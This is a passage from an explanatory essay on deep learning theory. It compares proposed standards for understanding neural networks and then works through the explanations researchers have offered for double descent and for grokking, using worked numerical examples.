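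Biderman and colleagues think it makes little sense to judge most current AI research this way, because that research isn't meant to produce theories that predict results across many settings. So they propose measuring progress by three abilities.

The first is to predict a property of a model before training finishes, and ideally before it begins. In 2023, for example, Biderman and colleagues predicted that language models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. In their first experiments, they found that the order of the training text made no difference, but later studies with better methods supported the prediction.

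The second is to notice that a training run is going wrong and redirect it. Chen and colleagues did a related experiment on language models, which suddenly develop an internal representation of syntax during training. They changed the timing of this development and confirmed that it triggers a later jump in grammatical ability.

The third is to design a training procedure that reliably produces properties chosen in advance. Suppose we want an image generator to show women in each profession as often as they appear in US labour statistics. No current training method achieves this, even when the training images have the same proportions.

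Biderman and colleagues describe each ability as harder than the one before. This ranking is reasonable for theories, but engineers can skip steps by trying many recipes until they find a good one, without being able to predict what any of them will do. Biderman and colleagues accept that someone could do this without knowing why the recipe works, and that someone could predict a property just by fitting a curve to past runs. They therefore call the three abilities necessary but not sufficient signs of understanding. Friedman had similarly pointed out that we can use a barometer to predict a storm, but it doesn't help us understand why the storm occurs.

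Simon and colleagues want something more specific, a theory they call learning mechanics. It would treat training as motion through the space of possible parameter values, with gradients playing the part of forces. They set seven requirements for it:

- Fundamental: it starts from the equations of training, and theorists must eventually derive any other assumptions from these.
- Mathematical: its statements are quantitative and unambiguous.
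- Predictive: simple, repeatable measurements support its claims.
- Comprehensive: it covers the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in a single picture, though not in every detail.
- Intuitive: it is simple and makes deep learning less mysterious.
- Useful: engineers can use it to reduce trial and error, design datasets and make AI safer.
- Humble: it comes with a clear account of where it stops working.

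Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear ones.
- Networks become easier to analyse in extreme limits, such as infinite width, much as the ideal gas law comes from assuming an infinite number of particles.
- Some coarse measurements obey simple laws. Late in training, for example, a classifier's internal representations cluster around one point for each category, and these points are evenly spaced, so that three categories form an equilateral triangle.
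- Theorists have worked out what some hyperparameters do. These are the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate.
- Very different systems often behave alike. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise.

This is good evidence that theory can explain parts of deep learning, but weaker evidence for a single theory. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no unified framework yet exists for solvable networks that are nonlinear in both their data and their parameters. By Friedman's standard, the five successes remain separate until someone derives them from a common source.

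The two standards differ most clearly over mathematics. Biderman and colleagues welcome theories that yield reliable inferences without exact equations, but Simon and colleagues would not count such theories as mechanics. As an example of a good scientific prediction, Biderman and colleagues cite one that Charles Darwin made in 1862 after examining an orchid from Madagascar. The orchid keeps its nectar in a spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and Darwin predicted that a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it must live there. Naturalists found the moth more than four decades later. Simon and colleagues concede that mechanics alone would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. Biderman and colleagues also want theories of social bias and memorisation.

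The requirement of humility has no counterpart in Kuhn's list, and it makes it harder to test broad theories on edge cases, as Jeffares and van der Schaar recommend. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small or handcrafted settings. The best-known example of grokking, a small network learning division modulo 97, is both small and handcrafted. If learning mechanics failed there, its supporters could reply that it was never meant to apply. That reply is fair if they set the theory's limits before the experiment, but ad hoc if they redraw them after each failure, as the bread theorist did with Pont-Saint-Esprit.

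### Five kinds of reuse

Reusable understanding is anything learned in one setting that works in another. It comes in five kinds:

- A prediction is a forecast of what will happen in a new setting. For example, AI companies use results from smaller models to forecast the final loss of a large one before they pay to train it.
- A design rule is an instruction for building or training networks. One such rule concerns the batch size, the number of training examples used to compute each step. An engineer who doubles the batch size can usually double the learning rate and halve the number of steps, and training will follow nearly the same path.
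- A measuring tool is a procedure that researchers can apply to other networks. For example, the theory of very wide networks has led to methods for estimating which training examples are responsible for a behaviour.
- A concept is a distinction that helps researchers sort new cases. One example is the difference between lazy training, in which a network's internal features barely change, and rich training, in which they change substantially.
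- A counterexample is a case that shows a general belief to be false. Some researchers hoped to understand networks through neurons that respond to only one category of image. Leavitt and Morcos found that such neurons actually harm performance, and Ranadive and colleagues later showed that they are left over from early training.

Reuse is a separate question from breadth, and there are examples of every combination:

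| | Produced something reusable | Has produced little so far |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The softmax instability found through grokking | The prime-number count |
| Broad | The noise theory of stochastic gradient descent | Learning as compression |

Studying grokking led Prieto and colleagues to notice that softmax, the arithmetic step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, can be numerically unstable. They developed a more stable alternative. Because softmax is so common, their version could be useful in many networks that never grok.

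The theory of noise in stochastic gradient descent also extends to other optimisers. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a random batch of examples, so every step is slightly inaccurate. Theorists model this as smooth motion with random jolts, and can derive from it the rule that the learning rate should double when the batch size doubles. Malladi and colleagues extended the approach to adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter, and argued that their learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size. An engineer who quadruples the batch size should therefore multiply the learning rate by four in stochastic gradient descent but only by two in an adaptive optimiser.

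The idea of learning as compression is at least as broad. On this view, a network learns by keeping the information useful for prediction and discarding the rest. Simon and colleagues find this insightful and think something like it is probably true, but they say a major remaining question is how to make it concrete enough to act on.

A theory's breadth depends on what it claims, but its reuse also depends on what other people manage to do with it. Some results are useful even to people who don't know the explanation. Engineers can follow the batch-size rule, for example, without knowing about random jolts. A theory can also move from the right-hand column to the left when someone finds a way to measure its quantities. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that two explanations can be equally accurate but differ in usefulness, and they expect broad ones to be more useful. That expectation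 is reasonable because a broad theory applies in more places. But someone still has to connect the theory to quantities that an engineer can measure or change, and for compression that work is largely unfinished.

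## Correcting an old theory to account for an anomaly: double descent

Statisticians had a broad theory of generalisation long before deep learning became popular. According to the bias-variance trade-off, a model with too few parameters misses real patterns and a model with too many fits accidents in its training data, so the best size lies somewhere in between. In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows, which looked like a counterexample. Researchers tried to find out which part of the theory was wrong instead of simply exempting neural networks from it.

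### The bias-variance trade-off

Suppose the true cost of a basket of fruit is 10 coins, and many people train the same kind of model, each on their own set of receipts. If their predictions average 12 coins, the model has a bias of 2. Variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own average, and we can suppose it is 1. The average squared error is then 2² + 1 = 5. In general:

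average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

The noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict. This equation, the bias-variance decomposition, is pure algebra.

The trade-off is the further claim that bias falls and variance rises as a model becomes more complex. The fall in bias matters more at first and the rise in variance matters more later, so test error follows a U-shaped curve. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, warned that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quoted this warning in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, the paper that gave double descent its name.

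### The experiments

Belkin and colleagues started with a network whose first layer computes fixed random features, so training adjusts only the output weights. They trained versions of different sizes on 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Test error followed the usual U until the network had 10,000 features, just enough to fit every training image. At this size, called the interpolation threshold, the network was useless as a classifier. With more features, the error fell again, eventually below the bottom of the U.

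They found a similar curve when they trained all the layers of a small network on 4,000 images of digits. The network had ten outputs per image, so it had 40,000 numbers to fit. The peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units.

Belkin and colleagues suggested that a larger model can fit the data perfectly in more ways, including smoother ones with smaller weights. When they fitted a curve through ten points, the size of the weights was about 695 with 40 random features and 159 with 4,000, measured on a common scale. The peak was already known, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) lists forerunners from 1989 and 1990, both in physics journals.

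Nakkiran and colleagues then looked for the peak in modern networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, and trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data. With clean labels on CIFAR-10, test error only levelled off around the threshold, but giving wrong labels to a random 5% of the training images was enough to produce a peak. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, and on two translation tasks, a peak appeared without added label errors.

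To predict where the peak would fall, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. They expected the peak to occur when this number is close to the number of training examples. Longer training raises effective model complexity, so a large network should pass through the peak during a single run. In many of their runs with label noise, test error did fall, rise and fall again over time. More data should move the peak towards larger models, so it could hurt a model of intermediate size. Some of their translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

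These predictions can be tested independently, so the hypothesis is not ad hoc, but part of it is imprecise. Near the threshold, greater complexity "might decrease or increase the test error", and Nakkiran and colleagues could not specify how wide this critical interval is. A defender could excuse many failed predictions by claiming that they fall inside it. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) also offers a rival explanation of double descent over training time. It attributes the effect to the sum of two U-shaped trade-offs that reach their minima at different times, and reports that it occurs in underparameterised models too.

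### Why the error peaks

The fruit shop example is enough to produce a peak. Apples cost 1 coin and pears cost 2. One receipt shows 10 apples and 10 pears for 30 coins. Another shows 10 apples and 11 pears, which should cost 32, but the cashier charges 33. With two prices to find and two receipts, the only prices that fit are 0 for apples and 3 for pears. The receipts differ by only one pear, so the fitted price of a pear is the difference between the two bills, and the cashier's mistake makes up a third of that difference.

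If we throw away the second receipt, many pairs of prices fit. The pair with the smallest sum of squares, which gradient descent finds when it starts from zero, is 1.5 and 1.5. These prices are also wrong, but their error on a basket of 10 apples is 5 coins instead of 10, so the extra receipt made the model worse.

*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) worked out the general case. Hastie had also co-written the textbook with the warning about zero training error. The paper's model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of p features, with the weights fitted to n training examples. If several sets of weights fit the examples perfectly, the model uses the one with the smallest sum of squares. In the simplest version, the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the true outcome is a weighted sum of these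 features plus noise of variance s2. The squares of the true weights add up to r2, and g = p/n is the ratio of parameters to samples.

When g is below 1, the fitted weights are correct on average, so there is no bias. To find the variance, we split the feature space into p perpendicular directions. In each direction, the noise contributes s2 divided by the sum of the training points' squared coordinates in that direction. For normally distributed features, the p contributions add up to s2 × p/(n − p − 1) on average, which is approximately s2 × g/(1 − g) when n and p are both large.

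When g is above 1, the n examples cover only n of the p directions, and the fitted weights have no component in the others. A random n-dimensional slice of the space captures a fraction n/p = 1/g of the squared length of the true weights on average, so the model loses r2 × (1 − 1/g). This is the squared bias. The variance now has n contributions instead of p, which add up to s2 × n/(p − n − 1), or s2/(g − 1) for large n and p. Leaving out the noise in the test outcomes themselves, the error is therefore:

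- below g = 1: s2 × g/(1 − g)
- above g = 1: r2 × (1 − 1/g) + s2/(g − 1)

With s2 = 1 and r2 = 4, the formulas give:

| g | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error with tuned ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 | 10 | 10.4 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.25 | 3.45 | 3.38 |

Variance causes the peak. Near g = 1, the training data barely vary in some directions, such as the difference between the two receipts, and the model divides the noise by a number close to zero. With many more features than examples, the model can spread the fit to the noise across them, so each weight stays small. So above the threshold, extra parameters reduce variance and increase bias, the opposite of what the textbook trade-off predicts.

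### How ridge regularisation removes the peak

Ridge regularisation, the counterpart of weight decay in linear regression, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. In the fruit shop with both receipts, we can add the sum of the squared prices to the sum of the squared bill errors and minimise the total. The estimated prices change from 0 and 3 to about 1.21 and 1.84, close to the true prices even though the cashier's mistake is still in the data.

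The penalty limits the effect of dividing by small numbers. If e is the average squared spread of the data in some direction, the variance from that direction is proportional to 1/e without a penalty, so it grows without limit as e approaches zero. With a penalty of strength λ, it is proportional to e/(e + λ)², which never exceeds 1/(4λ). The penalty adds some bias because it also shrinks weights that were right.

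Hastie and colleagues showed that the best strength in this simple model is λ = s2 × g/r2. The last column of the table uses this λ, and the error rises smoothly from 0.70 to 3.38 with no peak. They also proved that cross-validation, which tests each setting on examples left out of the fit, does as well as this λ when n and p are large. An engineer can therefore remove the peak without knowing s2 or r2.

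### When a larger model does better

The table has a second descent but no advantage for large models. Above the threshold the lowest error is 3, at g = 2, while a model with half as many parameters as examples has an error of 1. There is also no first descent, because the error is zero at g = 0 and rises as g approaches the threshold. The model includes every feature that matters, however small g is, so a larger g only means less data per parameter.

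Hastie and colleagues get the full double descent by assuming that a small model lacks some of the relevant features. Suppose the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + g)², with s2 and r2 as before. Their formula then gives an error of 4 with no features, 3.72 at g = 0.2, infinity at g = 1, and 3.38 at g = 3. The model at g = 3 has the lowest error of the four because its added features contain new information.

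The missing signal also acts as noise, so the variance has two parts, one from errors in the outcomes and one from the missing features. When the outcomes have no errors (s2 = 0), the second part is still about 10 at g = 0.9. This may be why Nakkiran and colleagues saw peaks without label noise. They too suspected that added label noise only stands in for a mismatch between the model and the data.

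At g = 1, tuned ridge regression reduces the error even further, to about 2.65, which is lower than either minimum of the unregularised curve. The best size for a well-regularised model is therefore close to the worst size for an unregularised one.

In another version, each feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables that determine the outcome. Adding features averages out the measurement noise, so the error keeps falling as the model grows. With many more features than examples, the best ridge penalty is zero even though the outcomes are noisy. This is a case of benign overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data perfectly with little or no increase in test error. The name comes from work on linear regression by Peter Bartlett and colleagues. The model is still effectively regularised, though, because noise in the features has much the same effect as a ridge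 penalty, as Hastie and colleagues explain.

### Two ways to add parameters

In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) questioned the horizontal axis of double descent curves. They repeated Belkin and colleagues' experiments on methods other than deep learning and found that each curve joins two ways of adding parameters.

Decision trees are the easiest case. A tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome in each leaf. Belkin and colleagues added leaves to one tree until it fitted the training data perfectly. The tree could not use any more leaves, so they then averaged the predictions of an increasing number of fully grown trees. The test error peaked where they switched methods. When Curth and colleagues varied only the number of leaves, the error followed a U-shaped curve or only fell, and when they varied only the number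 of trees, it fell. They could move the peak or remove it by switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier.

In linear regression the switch is harder to see. Above the threshold p = n, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights is the same as the one you get by first condensing all p features into n new ones, without using the outcomes, and then fitting an ordinary regression to those. Adding more features improves the condensed ones, but the number of fitted weights stays at n. Curth and colleagues controlled the two stages separately and could again put the peak where they liked, or even make several peaks.

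They then replaced the raw parameter count with effective parameters, a measure of how flexibly a fitted model responds to its data. All the methods they studied predict a new outcome as a weighted sum of the training outcomes, and the measure uses these weights:

effective parameters = n × average over inputs of (sum of squared weights)

A model that averages the 10 nearest of 10,000 training examples gives each of those 10 a weight of 1/10. The squared weights add up to 1/10, so the model has 1,000 effective parameters. A model that copies the single nearest example has 10,000.

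The count can differ between training inputs and new inputs. Above the threshold, regression reproduces each training outcome exactly, so the count on training inputs stays at n however large the model becomes, while the count on new inputs falls. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the count on new inputs, the second descent became part of a single U-shaped curve in all three of their cases.

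The fold also appears in the least-squares table. For a linear model, the number of effective parameters on new inputs is n times the variance divided by s2. Since s2 is 1 in the table, the variance column is also the number of effective parameters per training example. In order of this number, the three rows above the threshold have errors of 3.45 at 0.25, 3 at 1 and 10.4 at 10, which form a U. But the rows for g = 0.5 and g = 2 both have one effective parameter per example, with errors of 1 and 3. The count doesn't determine the error on its own because it leaves out bias.

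This makes the restored U less impressive than it looks. Variance causes the peak, and for linear models the new axis is the variance in different units, so the peak was bound to move to the far end of the plot. The experiments that moved the peak are better evidence. If reaching zero training error caused the second descent, changing the switching point should not have shifted it. Curth and colleagues even produced second descents in models that never fit their training data perfectly.

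### How far the correction carries to deep networks

Curth and colleagues deliberately excluded deep networks. The least-squares results apply most directly to deep networks in lazy training, where the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. Hastie and colleagues warn that learning the features could significantly change the behaviour.

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar extended the measure in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024). They approximated each small step of training as linear and added up the steps, which let them write a trained network's predictions in terms of its training labels. When they enlarged networks trained on CIFAR10 past the threshold, the number of effective parameters kept rising on training images but fell on test images. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows a similar fall in a measure based on the curvature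 of the loss.

So the pattern carries over to deep networks, but much of the explanation does not. In linear regression, we can calculate the number of effective parameters from g before fitting. For a deep network, researchers have to train it and then measure that number. They do not yet have a general derivation of why training finds a fit that responds less to noise when the network is larger. They do have some indirect evidence that variance causes the peak in deep networks too. Nakkiran and colleagues found that combining several networks helps significantly near the threshold, as we would expect if variance were the cause, since averaging reduces variance.

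### Whether the old theory was wrong

The bias-variance decomposition is an identity, so double descent could not have refuted it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point and attributes the curve largely to the variance term. To check this, researchers have to measure bias and variance separately, because test error can fall while variance is still rising, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out.

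The version of the trade-off that counts parameters is false, because above g = 1 in the least-squares model, extra parameters lower the variance and raise the bias. The repair changed what counts as complexity, and it had testable consequences, such as where the peak would move. An ad hoc repair would have kept the old rule and exempted overparameterised models, as the bread theorist exempted Pont-Saint-Esprit. I would therefore call the theory corrected for linear regression, trees and boosting. For deep networks, "relabelled" is still partly fair, because researchers can get the new count only after training and so can learn little from it about a network nobody has trained.

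Some of the work proved useful well away from the peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar list benign overfitting, Ben Adlam and Jeffrey Pennington's re-examination of the trade-off, which splits the variance more finely, a rule for setting learning rates layer by layer, and the effective-parameter measure for networks. They helped develop the effective-parameter measure themselves, but it meets the standard for a reusable tool, since the 2024 paper also applies it to grokking. Benign overfitting is probably the most valuable of the four because it is relevant to every network that fits its data perfectly, whether or not anyone has seen a peak.

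### The peak in large-scale training

Jeffares and van der Schaar call double descent an edge case partly because it generally doesn't appear in studies of how large language models and image models improve with size. They suggest that regularisation hides it. One form of regularisation is early stopping, which ends training when performance on held-out data stops improving. Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments mostly support this explanation, although one set of networks on CIFAR-100 had a peak even with the best possible stopping time.

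Large models may also never reach the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet, with about a million images in a thousand categories, could take a billion parameters, more than many image networks had at the time. A language model trained on far more words than it has parameters, and on most of them only once, should be well to the left of the peak.

Recent work supports the claim for ordinary training, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) reports no double descent, but its experiments could easily have missed a peak. The paper gives two likely reasons for not finding one. The experiments recorded the best validation loss reached so far, which suppresses the peak much as early stopping does, and the model sizes were far enough apart for a narrow peak to fall between them.

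*Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports double descent in a newer kind of model, the diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

For language models, the most relevant evidence comes from *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026). There, 10% of the training text consisted of repeats of a smaller pool. The damage to the loss was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, and larger models reached this worst point with fewer repeats of a larger pool. According to the fitted trend, a model ten times as large reaches it after about a ninth as many repeats. Because the damage may be worst when a model can only just memorise the pool, this looks related to double descent in model size, though it isn't an example of it. A developer who runs short of new text and repeats the best documents could therefore hit a peak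 in the loss that fresh text would have avoided.

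## Rival explanations of one result: grokking

Double descent conflicted with a theory that statisticians had used for decades, so researchers knew what they had to correct. Grokking, in which a network fits its training data quickly but generalises only much later, did not contradict any one theory so directly. Researchers have proposed at least seven explanations of it since 2022. All are post hoc, because the result came first, but some predict much more about other experiments than others do.

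### The original experiment

In arithmetic modulo 5, only the remainder after division by 5 counts. Since 4 × 3 = 12 leaves a remainder of 2, the answer to 2 ÷ 3 is 4. Power and colleagues used division modulo 97, which gives 9,312 equations. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, on a random half of the equations and tested it on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy hardly improved in the first 100,000 steps and was almost perfect only after close to a million.

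The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained networks on different shares of all the equations in a related task, combining permutations of five objects. When the share was 25–30%, reducing it by one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50%. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

*Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets* reports that weight decay improved generalisation more than any other method tested, and needed less than half as much data as most of the others. But the paper's million-step run, the best-known example of grokking, used no weight decay, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. An explanation that relies on weight decay therefore cannot account for that run without some addition.

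### Slow representations and oversized weights

Some of the earliest work attributed the delay to representations, the lists of numbers that a network uses internally for each input symbol. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) presents a toy theory that predicts how structured representations form and how this depends on the amount of data. Suppose a network has to add whole numbers from 0 to 96. If it arranges them in order along a line, the rest of the network only has to tell 193 possible sums apart, rather than memorise the 4,753 pairs it would face if they were scattered at random. On this view, a network that learns its representations faster should generalise sooner, and Liu and colleagues found that this happens when the representations have a higher learning rate than the rest of the network.

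The other early explanation concerns the weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trained networks while holding this norm at different values. Above a certain norm, training loss was always low, but test loss was lowest near that norm and rose on either side. A network that starts with oversized weights therefore quickly finds a perfect fit nearby, and then has to wait for weight decay to shrink its weights. The norm falls exponentially, so:

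delay ≈ ln(starting norm ÷ best norm) ÷ weight decay

If the starting norm is twice the best one and weight decay shrinks the norm by 0.1% per step, the delay is about 690 steps. Halving the weight decay raises the delay to about 1,390 steps. In a small test network, the time to fit the training data did not depend on weight decay, but the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it, as the formula predicts.

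Liu, Michaud and Tegmark then used the explanation to produce grokking on tasks where nobody had seen it. They trained a network on only 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST images, with larger starting weights than usual, and its test accuracy rose long after it had fitted the training set. A network trained on film reviews, with starting weights six times the normal size, overfitted within 100 steps and began to generalise only after about 1,000. They also nearly eliminated grokking on an addition task by keeping the weights small throughout.

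These experiments show that weight norm is much more than a description of one curve, although the delays on ordinary data were less dramatic. However, a network trained on molecules grokked without weight decay, so Liu, Michaud and Tegmark had to assume that something else in training was shrinking its weights. Norm also cannot fully explain grokking, since one can change the norm of many networks by rescaling their layers without changing their predictions. To explain why arithmetic networks grok even with normal starting weights, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark returned to representations. A norm that suits random representations is too large for good ones, so the network has to shrink its weights after it finds good representations.

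### The Fourier circuit for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a network that has grokked computes its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with strong weight decay. The network memorised the training pairs early and generalised after about 10,000 passes through them.

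The network adds numbers much as a clock adds hours. On a 12-hour clock, 9 o'clock is a turn of 270° from the top and 5 hours is a further 150°. The total of 420° is one full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. The network does this in four steps:

1. It turns each input into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle A = a × k × 360°/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine.
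2. It combines the two inputs using the school formulas cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
3. For each possible answer c, with angle C, it computes cos(A + B − C). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.
4. It repeats this at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds the results and picks the answer with the highest total.

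One frequency alone would separate the correct answer too weakly from some wrong ones. An answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the correct answer, but −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies counted equally, its total would be about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from its output greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. If the five frequencies had merely accompanied the real computation, removing everything else should have increased the loss.

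They could then follow the circuit through training. For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 it built the circuit, while its test loss hardly changed. Then weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit's output, and test accuracy jumped. So the network was making steady progress during the long plateau. How sudden the final improvement looks depends partly on whether one plots accuracy or loss.

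The method of looking inside the network has proved easier to reuse than the circuit. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms, the mathematics behind these frequencies, elegant but "specific to the modular addition task". Multiplication seemed to need a messier circuit until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) analysed it in different coordinates. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents, which the network does on a clock. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a model that adds numbers shown as images.

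However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks can learn different circuits for the same task when the training settings change. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that knowing the circuit is not enough to predict when a network will grok.

### Circuit efficiency and ungrokking

The Fourier circuit shows what the network learns, but not why training would replace a memorising circuit that already fits the training data perfectly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that the generalising circuit is more efficient because it produces equally high scores for the right answers with smaller weights. Training rewards high scores, and weight decay penalises large weights. Once both circuits exist, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the efficient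 one and weakening the other. The delay occurs because the network learns the memorising circuit more quickly.

A memorising circuit has to store every new training example, so it should become less efficient as the dataset grows. A circuit that adds can handle new examples without changing. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on random labels, which they could only memorise. With more data, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, but networks that had learned to add did not.

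The two circuits should therefore be equally efficient at some critical dataset size. If a network that has grokked continues training on a dataset smaller than this, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising and the network should stop generalising, which Varma and colleagues called "ungrokking". They also predicted that the critical size would not depend on the strength of weight decay, which penalises both circuits alike. They trained networks on the full addition table modulo 113 and then on subsets of it. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell sharply from near perfect to near zero, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided.

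Ungrokking is impressive evidence because nobody had reported the effect before, the prediction specified where it should occur and what should not affect it, and the experiment could easily have contradicted it. Varma and colleagues also saw the drop on several other tasks.

The evidence for the other new effect, "semi-grokking", is weaker. Near the critical size, a network might settle on a mixture of both circuits and generalise only partly. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did this, including one that ended at 83% test accuracy. But the theory was also consistent with networks settling on just one circuit, so a complete absence of semi-grokking would not have refuted it.

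Varma and colleagues say their explanation's biggest limitation is that it relies on weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent has some built-in preference that acts like weight decay when none is applied. This addition is close to ad hoc until someone specifies the preference and measures its strength, because a defender could otherwise assume whatever strength each run requires. Ungrokking remains good evidence for the theory in networks trained with weight decay.

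### Grokking without weight decay

Two explanations deal directly with runs without weight decay. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, studied adaptive optimisers, which set the step size separately for each parameter. Very late in training, these optimisers can alternate between stable and unstable periods, called slingshots, in which the norm of the last layer's weights rises and falls in cycles. They found that, when training had no explicit regularisation, grokking almost always began at the start of a slingshot and did not happen without one.

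This fits the million-step run, which used an adaptive optimiser and no weight decay. But the timing alone doesn't show that slingshots cause generalisation, and they aren't always necessary. Varma and colleagues saw grokking without them in most of their experiments. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, produced grokking in a simple model with neither an adaptive optimiser nor weight decay.

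Prieto and colleagues (2025) asked instead why many networks without regularisation never grok. According to *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026), they attribute this to rounding error in softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Suppose there are two possible answers and the right one scores 17 points higher. Its probability is 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁷), and e⁻¹⁷ is about 0.00000004, so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds the denominator to exactly 1. The computed probability is then also 1, and the part of the gradient that should keep raising the right answer's score becomes zero. The network stops learning before it finds a solution that generalises.

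This explanation predicts that more careful arithmetic should allow some networks to grok without weight decay, and that the failure can occur in any classifier with the same softmax. It is compatible with explanations based on circuit efficiency or representations, because it explains what can stop training from reaching a better solution, not what makes that solution better.

### Lazy and rich training

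Starting weights help determine whether training is lazy, meaning that a network's features barely change, or rich, meaning that they change substantially. In a network with just two weights, u turns the input into a feature and v turns the feature into a prediction. Suppose training has to raise the product uv by 1. If both weights start at 10, each has to grow by only 0.5%, so the feature barely changes. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow about tenfold.

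Kumar and colleagues explained grokking as a late change from lazy to rich training. At first the network fits the training data using the features it started with, which are often useless for new data. Later it learns better features and generalises. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) notes that this account does not need explicit regularisation, which is an advantage over circuit efficiency. Kumar and colleagues' account also helps explain why larger starting weights produced grokking on images and film reviews, since larger weights tend to make training lazier.

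The theoretical support is partial. Lyu and colleagues proved that a sharp change from lazy to rich training occurs in a broad class of networks with weight decay. But Xu and colleagues point out that the proof guarantees only that training reaches a point satisfying certain necessary conditions for the best solution, not that the network groks. Mohamadi and colleagues proved a result for two-layer networks learning modular addition, but did not show that gradient descent finds the small-weight solution that generalises.

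A lazy-to-rich account predicts that a model whose features cannot change will not grok. Some such models do grok, so the account cannot explain every case.

### Two time scales in ridge regression

In ridge regression, all the features are fixed, and the penalty on squared weights acts as weight decay. Suppose the model has two weights that should both be zero, and both start at 1. The training examples vary only in the feature belonging to the first weight, while the test examples vary in both. Training data therefore push only on the first weight, and weight decay pulls on both. At each step, gradient descent multiplies a weight by:

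1 − learning rate × (data curvature + weight decay)

The data curvature measures how strongly the training loss depends on that weight. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.001, the two weights behave very differently:

| | Data curvature | Multiplier per step | Steps to shrink to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight, seen in training | 1 | 0.8999 | about 44 |
| Second weight, unseen in training | 0 | 0.9999 | about 46,000 |

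After 44 steps, the squared training error has fallen to 0.01% of its starting value. The second weight is still at 99.6% of its starting size, so the model still does badly on test examples. Halving the weight decay doubles the time the model takes to generalise, to about 92,000 steps, but the training error still falls in 44. Without weight decay, the second weight never changes and the model never generalises.

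In the fruit shop example, guessed prices of 5 and 0 have errors of 4 and −2. These errors cancel on the receipt, so only weight decay removes them. If pears really were free, the guesses would be correct and weight decay would make them wrong. Slow shrinkage therefore produces grokking only when a solution with small weights is also the right one.

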